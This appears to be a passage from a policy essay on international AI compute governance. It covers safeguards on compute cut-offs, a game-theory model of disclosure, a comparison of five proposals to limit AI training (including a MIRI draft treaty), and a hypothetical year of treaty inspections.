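Compute providers, app stores and other intermediaries have little reason to resist pressure from officials, because losing one customer usually costs them much less than a dispute with a regulator. Similar pressure can also reduce genuine abuse, as it probably did at Civitai. But these companies would have the same incentive to give in whether an official was trying to stop a cyberattack or silence a critic.

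### Safeguards

| Objection | Main safeguards | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | High threshold set by law; court order for individual records; early deletion | Large customers still reveal their plans; records can leak |
| Providers' conflicts of interest | Independent body receives documents and approves refusals | Providers still see how much compute rivals use |
| Compliance costs | Spending-based trigger; shared identity checks | Fixed costs for small cloud companies |
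| Unequal reach | Reports shared with host countries; joint rules | Countries that control chip supplies keep most of the power |
| Political misuse | Published orders; a hearing before any cut-off; expiry dates | Courts may defer to claims of national security |

A separate rule should limit informal pressure by requiring officials to put every request to restrict a customer in writing, include the legal basis and evidence, and send the customer a copy. The law could also protect providers from penalties for ignoring requests made by phone, and require officials to publish each request within a year. Officials could still state their views publicly, but providers would have no legal reason to treat those statements as orders.

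Procedures alone may not restrain a determined official. The law in Lin's case already required Hegseth to consult other officials, find in writing that no milder measure would work, and explain his reasons to Congress. His lawyers conceded procedural errors. Agencies began dropping Claude within hours of Trump's post, and 27 days passed before Lin blocked the measures. A company that lost its compute for that long could miss a month of training and might lose its customers permanently.

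An order to cut off compute or close a service should therefore take effect only after a judge approves it. Officials could act alone for up to 72 hours in an emergency, such as an attack in progress. Requiring a judge's approval would have helped Anthropic in Lin's court, but perhaps not in the D.C. Circuit, where the majority deferred more to the Pentagon because the case involved national security.

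The objection about political misuse holds even with good safeguards, and it applies much more to the power to cut companies off from their suppliers than to the power to collect records. An official who misuses a compute report can embarrass a company or leak its plans, but one who can order suppliers to stop serving the company can put it out of business. A legislature that distrusts the executive could require the reports without creating a new power to deny service, and leave punishment to the ordinary courts.

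## How would the regime work if no one were racing to AGI?

Companies and governments resist even simple reporting rules partly because they are competing to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Many of them expect AGI to lead to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person. A company that believes this will treat a month's delay as a serious loss.

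### How a race distorts disclosure

A developer that tells a regulator about a planned training run risks a leak to its rivals, so it has an incentive to keep the run secret. Governments have a similar problem with one another. The US rule of November 2026 uses American control over chips mainly to hold back Chinese developers, which gives Beijing little reason to tell Washington where its data centres are. Regulators also fear that strict rules at home will slow their own companies while foreign ones carry on.

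Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. According to The Decoder, their statement says that every company and country faces pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools to coordinate do not exist yet. OpenAI did slow down alone for a time, pausing training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

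A simple game shows the problem. Suppose Larkfield AI, an invented developer, and one rival must each decide whether to disclose their large training runs. The table shows Larkfield's payoff for each outcome, and the rival's payoffs are symmetric.

| | Rival discloses | Rival hides |
|---|---|---|
| Larkfield discloses | 3 | 0 |
| Larkfield hides | 4 | 1 |

Larkfield gets one point more by hiding, whatever its rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both hide and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both disclosed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the AI companies.

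Now suppose a secret lead becomes worth much less, perhaps because governments have capped training or customers are allowed to buy only registered models. The 4 in the table falls to 2. If the rival discloses, Larkfield now does better by disclosing too, so mutual disclosure is stable. But mutual hiding is also stable, because a company that disclosed alone would get 0 instead of 1. Two companies that start out hiding could therefore keep hiding after the race has ended.

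Which outcome they reach depends on trust. Let *p* be the probability Larkfield assigns to the rival disclosing. Disclosing is worth 3*p* on average and hiding is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so disclosing is better only if *p* is above 50 per cent. Inspections lower that threshold. If inspectors catch one hider in four, and a caught company ends up with −1, hiding is worth 0.5 + 0.75*p*, and Larkfield should disclose if *p* is above 22 per cent. The same calculation for the original payoffs gives the first row below.

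| How likely the rival must be to disclose | No inspections | Inspectors catch one hider in four |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | Hiding always pays more | 67% |
| Not racing | 50% | 22% |

The payoffs are invented, so the exact percentages mean little. But inspections help in both rows, and the same inspectors achieve much more once the race is over.

### Five designs

Proposals for worldwide limits on AI training go back several years. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. More recent designs range from a complete treaty to a pair of principles.

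Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), proposes that companies first report every quarter how much compute they used to train and run any model above 10^25 operations in total or 10^18 operations per second. The first reports would be good-faith estimates, and later ones would include cryptographic proof. Governments would then cap the total compute behind any model's output at 10^27 operations and its running speed at 10^20 operations per second. Developers of systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous would also face strict liability, which means paying for harm even if they were not careless. Developers of systems that lacked one of those properties could qualify for ordinary liability.

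These caps are loose. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models fell far below the total cap. Aguirre also thinks current chips have the hardware features for a first version, such as a licence signal that a chip needs to keep working. That is more optimistic than *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which found that a built-in operation counter still needs research.

The most detailed design is a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and think superintelligence built with present methods could plausibly cause human extinction. Their treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. A run of that size costs only about $1.4 million at $2 per chip-hour. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval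 from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would see all the code and data. Smaller runs would need no permission.

The treaty would require any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips to be in a declared site under continuous monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and have about a fiftieth of the computing power that the US rule of November 2026 allows. Scher and colleagues chose this limit because 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods and faster AI chips. As a last resort, it would allow members to sabotage or destroy a data centre being used to build superintelligence.

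In 2025 the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that studies future technology, published the Tool AI Pathway, a scenario in which AI systems are powerful but controllable and have limited freedom to pursue goals on their own. The institute says in a separate post that it offers its scenarios as starting points for criticism and does not endorse them. A government that wanted this future would probably work through deployment services, for example by requiring a person's approval before an agent spends money or changes its own software. Compute providers could contribute little, because their records do not distinguish a controllable tool from an independent agent.

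In the US, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. The Act, which has not become law, would permanently ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had rules in place, and direct the government to seek international agreements (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Violators could face up to 20 years in prison (OECD, *US Lawmakers Propose Ban and Criminal Penalties for Superintelligent AI Development*, 2026).

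*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines the systems it bans very broadly. It includes any system that matches human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Most people would call that AGI, and a prosecutor could argue that some current models qualify. The definition also depends on what a system can do, which a compute provider has no way to measure, so the new regulator would need a separate compute trigger to find out about training runs before they produced a banned system.

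OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, published the newest proposal on 30 November 2026. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and to prove that they have enough safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI suggests perplexity as a shared measure, which has the weaknesses already described. Constantin points out that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, concludes that the proposal amounts to having no limits. That fairly describes what currently binds OpenAI, although a regulator could make the monitoring test a real requirement.

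Aguirre and the MIRI team describe most of what they would ask of each part of the AI stack. For the other three designs, the table lists the uses that would fit them best.

| Design | Compute providers | Registers and hubs | Deployment services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute accounting and caps | Check developers' totals; withhold the licence signal from chips | Licences that get stricter as capability rises | Enforce a speed limit on each model |
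| MIRI draft treaty | Declare sites and chips; admit inspectors | Approval of each medium-sized run; no hosting of prohibited research | Run existing models on monitored chips |
| Tool AI Pathway | Little direct role | Record how independently a system can act | Require approval for an agent's important actions |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Alert the regulator to large runs | Review of each model | Refuse to host banned systems |
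| OpenAI leaders' proposal | Compare declared runs with actual usage | Shared scores and evidence of safeguards | Show that people can monitor the model; report incidents |

### A year of operation

Suppose the US, China and most other countries combined Aguirre's looser limits with MIRI's inspection procedures, starting on 1 January. Each country has 120 days, until 1 May, to declare every cluster above the threshold in the US rule of November 2026, about 760 H100s. A hypothetical Malaysian company, Selat Cloud, declares 20,000 H100s, with their location, serial numbers and network links. Malaysia updates the list every 90 days and gives 14 days' notice before anyone moves chips between sites.

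In May Larkfield asks to train a new model, Heron 3, on 12,000 of Selat's chips for 120 days, or about 1.04 × 10^7 seconds. At 40 per cent utilisation the run would take:

12,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 1.04 × 10^7 ≈ 5 × 10^25 operations

Officials compare this total with the number of chips and the dates, read the safety plan and approve the run. From June to September, inspectors check that the site's power use and network traffic match the plan. Selat must warn them if Larkfield's usage passes 6 × 10^25.

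In October, Larkfield files a register entry with the final compute figure and its test results. The regulator repeats the most important tests before Larkfield's staff use the model for real work. Customers get access in November. The services that offer Heron 3 then report each quarter how many accounts they closed and why, and how much traffic nobody monitored. They report serious incidents within days.

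Later that month, American analysts notice that a Chinese site with 4,000 declared H100s is drawing about 10 megawatts. Each chip and its share of the server draw 1.25 kilowatts, so 4,000 chips would draw only 5 megawatts. The US asks for an explanation. Under the timetable Scher and colleagues propose, China must acknowledge the question within 36 hours and answer within five days. China says the remaining power goes to ordinary servers.

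The Americans are not convinced and request an inspection. Once the treaty's executive council approves it, inspectors must get access within 24 hours. They find 3,500 extra chips, whose serial numbers show that the operator moved them from another declared site without giving notice. Records of the chips' activity indicate that they were running a finished model. The operator pays a fine, China corrects its list and the US drops the complaint.

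Ending the race this way depends on China's consent. In the draft treaty, the council must approve inspections by consensus, and its first two members are the US and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it. An AI treaty should at least deny a vote to the country under suspicion.

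The timetable would also be too slow for MIRI's own limit. At 40 per cent utilisation, 10,000 H100s pass 10^24 operations in about three days, but the complaint and inspection take at least six days. Continuous monitoring inside declared sites would therefore have to catch most violations. A looser limit of 10^25 operations would give inspectors more time, because the same chips would need 29 days to reach it, but it would also permit more capable models.

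### What becomes easier, and what stays hard

Officials could take longer to decide whether to approve each training run. Today a developer that waits a month for approval may fall behind one that didn't ask. If every large run in the world needed approval, the delay would cost money but give nobody a lead. Companies could also tell one another about failed tests and near misses with less fear of helping a competitor. OpenAI has already asked for common incident-reporting protocols in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*.

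Access to chips could become a reward for taking part. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would normally allow chip sales between members and bar sales to countries outside it. Malaysia would then have a reason to report fully on its data centres, whereas the November rule gives it a reason to buy Chinese chips.

Without a race to AGI, companies would still compete commercially and want to hide their customer lists and training methods. Armed forces would still object to foreign inspectors in their data centres. For such sites, Scher and colleagues would rely more on automated checks and less on physical access, though they admit that other members might think this unfair. Criminals would still use chatbots for fraud.

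A treaty cannot recall models that people have already downloaded. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models using more than 10^24 operations each, many of them open-weight. The MIRI draft lets people keep using these models but bans training them further with more than 10^23 operations.

Verifying how people use existing models may be the hardest part. The MIRI plan focuses on training because in August 2025 existing models did not clearly seem able to speed up AI research much. That assumption is now weak. By June 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's internal code, according to Axios. If existing models can help discover better training methods, inspectors have to know what those models are used for as well as whether anyone is training a new one. Scher and colleagues accept that monitoring use would be more invasive.

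### Objections and replies

**Falling compute needs** could make any cap obsolete. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, and a later central estimate is sixfold. To keep covering the same abilities, a limit of 16 H100s would have to drop below two after two years at the lower rate, and below half a chip at the higher rate. Inspectors would then have to monitor personal computers, which the MIRI team considers wrong even if it is possible.

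This is their reason for restricting research. They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, so inspectors could interview many of them and track their job changes. But inspectors would learn less from interviews if AI agents did much of the work. Aguirre instead expects to lower his caps over time and concedes that compute may eventually stop mattering. He argues that even a temporary limit would allow time to develop rules based on measured capability. A temporary limit is more realistic than a worldwide ban on ideas, but it also means the regime can't rely on his caps alone.

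Cheating is easier at small sites than at large ones. The table assumes 40 per cent utilisation and current algorithms. Its last column shows whether the MIRI team thinks outsiders could find each site.

| Hidden H100s | Time to 10^24 operations | Time to 10^26 operations | Could outsiders find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 days | 290 days | Probably |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years | Unclear |
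| 100 | 290 days | 79 years | Quite difficult |

A hidden site with 1,000 chips could break MIRI's limit within a month, but it would need years to complete a run of 10^26 operations. Governments would have other sources of evidence, including chip sales records, electricity data and people who work at the site. The draft treaty offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families. These methods should work fairly well against a large secret project but poorly against many small ones.

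A country can also leave openly. The draft requires 12 months' notice and the removal or destruction of the country's large chip clusters. North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and built weapons despite sanctions, so a determined government might ignore such terms.

**Lost benefits** would depend on where the limit is set. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's leaders say it is imperative to keep building smarter AI, which they say already speeds up scientific discovery and helps find treatments for diseases. *Keep the Future Human* replies that tools built with smaller models would still be an enormous industry. The MIRI draft allows exceptions for medicine and self-driving vehicles and lets people keep using current systems. These replies are stronger for single-purpose products than for general models, which are useful in research partly because they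 combine knowledge from many fields. A ban at 10^24 would sacrifice a great deal of that usefulness, while a cap of 10^27 would sacrifice little for now.

The regime could **entrench incumbents**. Under the MIRI limit, a company that had already trained a model with 10^26 operations could keep selling it, while a newcomer could never train an equal one. The US and China would hold a similar advantage over other countries through their seats on the council. Newcomers could still build on open-weight models, within the limit on further training. A regulator could help them more by requiring the owners of older closed models to offer access on equal terms, or by controlling the prices they charge, as governments do with electricity networks. Aguirre's higher cap leaves more room for new developers, though few could afford to come near it. Under OpenAI's proposal, companies that agree on limits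 among themselves could choose limits that suit them, so outsiders should have a say.

Scher and colleagues accept that authoritarian governments could misuse powers to track chips and researchers, but argue that without an agreement, one to ten people might end up controlling superintelligence. This is a reasonable argument for accepting some inspection, but domestic rules still require court orders and published decisions.

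### Does the race have to end first?

Aguirre argues that the US and China must each first decide, for their own reasons, not to build superintelligence, and that an agreement can then assure each that the other is keeping to the same decision. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to halt AI development. They estimated that if the US paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

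They also describe a gradual path that could begin while the race continues. The two governments would first set up hotlines and declare that they would not start AI cyberattacks on each other's power grids, hospitals or banks. Next they would exchange annual confidential lists of their most consequential AI systems, data centres and hardware, and announce very large training runs in advance. They would test ways to verify chip use before agreeing to any ban.

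Arms control provides some support for this order, because rival governments have often accepted limits while they remained rivals. In 1963 the US and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left out underground tests, which were difficult to detect. The START I treaty of 1991 led to hundreds of inspections in its first few years. Such agreements can fail, as when the US left a treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, citing Russian violations.

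AI companies have become more willing to accept limits. In June 2026 Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. By mid-July the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a call for regulation, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). OpenAI's leaders have also asked for an international body that could slow frontier development, according to The Decoder. These statements required little of the companies, so OpenAI's September pause is better evidence of their willingness. But it was unclear how many legislators would back the Act, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

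Within one country, a government can bind all companies at once, so it doesn't have to wait for them to stop racing. Between countries, it is best to start with measures that do little harm if the other side cheats. A government that shares a confidential list of its largest data centres gives away little, since satellites can already see most of them, but one that stops training its best models could lose its lead within months if its rival carried on in secret. Declarations of clusters, notices of large training runs and incident reports can therefore come first, and caps should wait until inspectors have tested the declarations. Accurate declarations would also give each side less reason to fear that the other is hiding a larger project, a fear that helps keep the race going.
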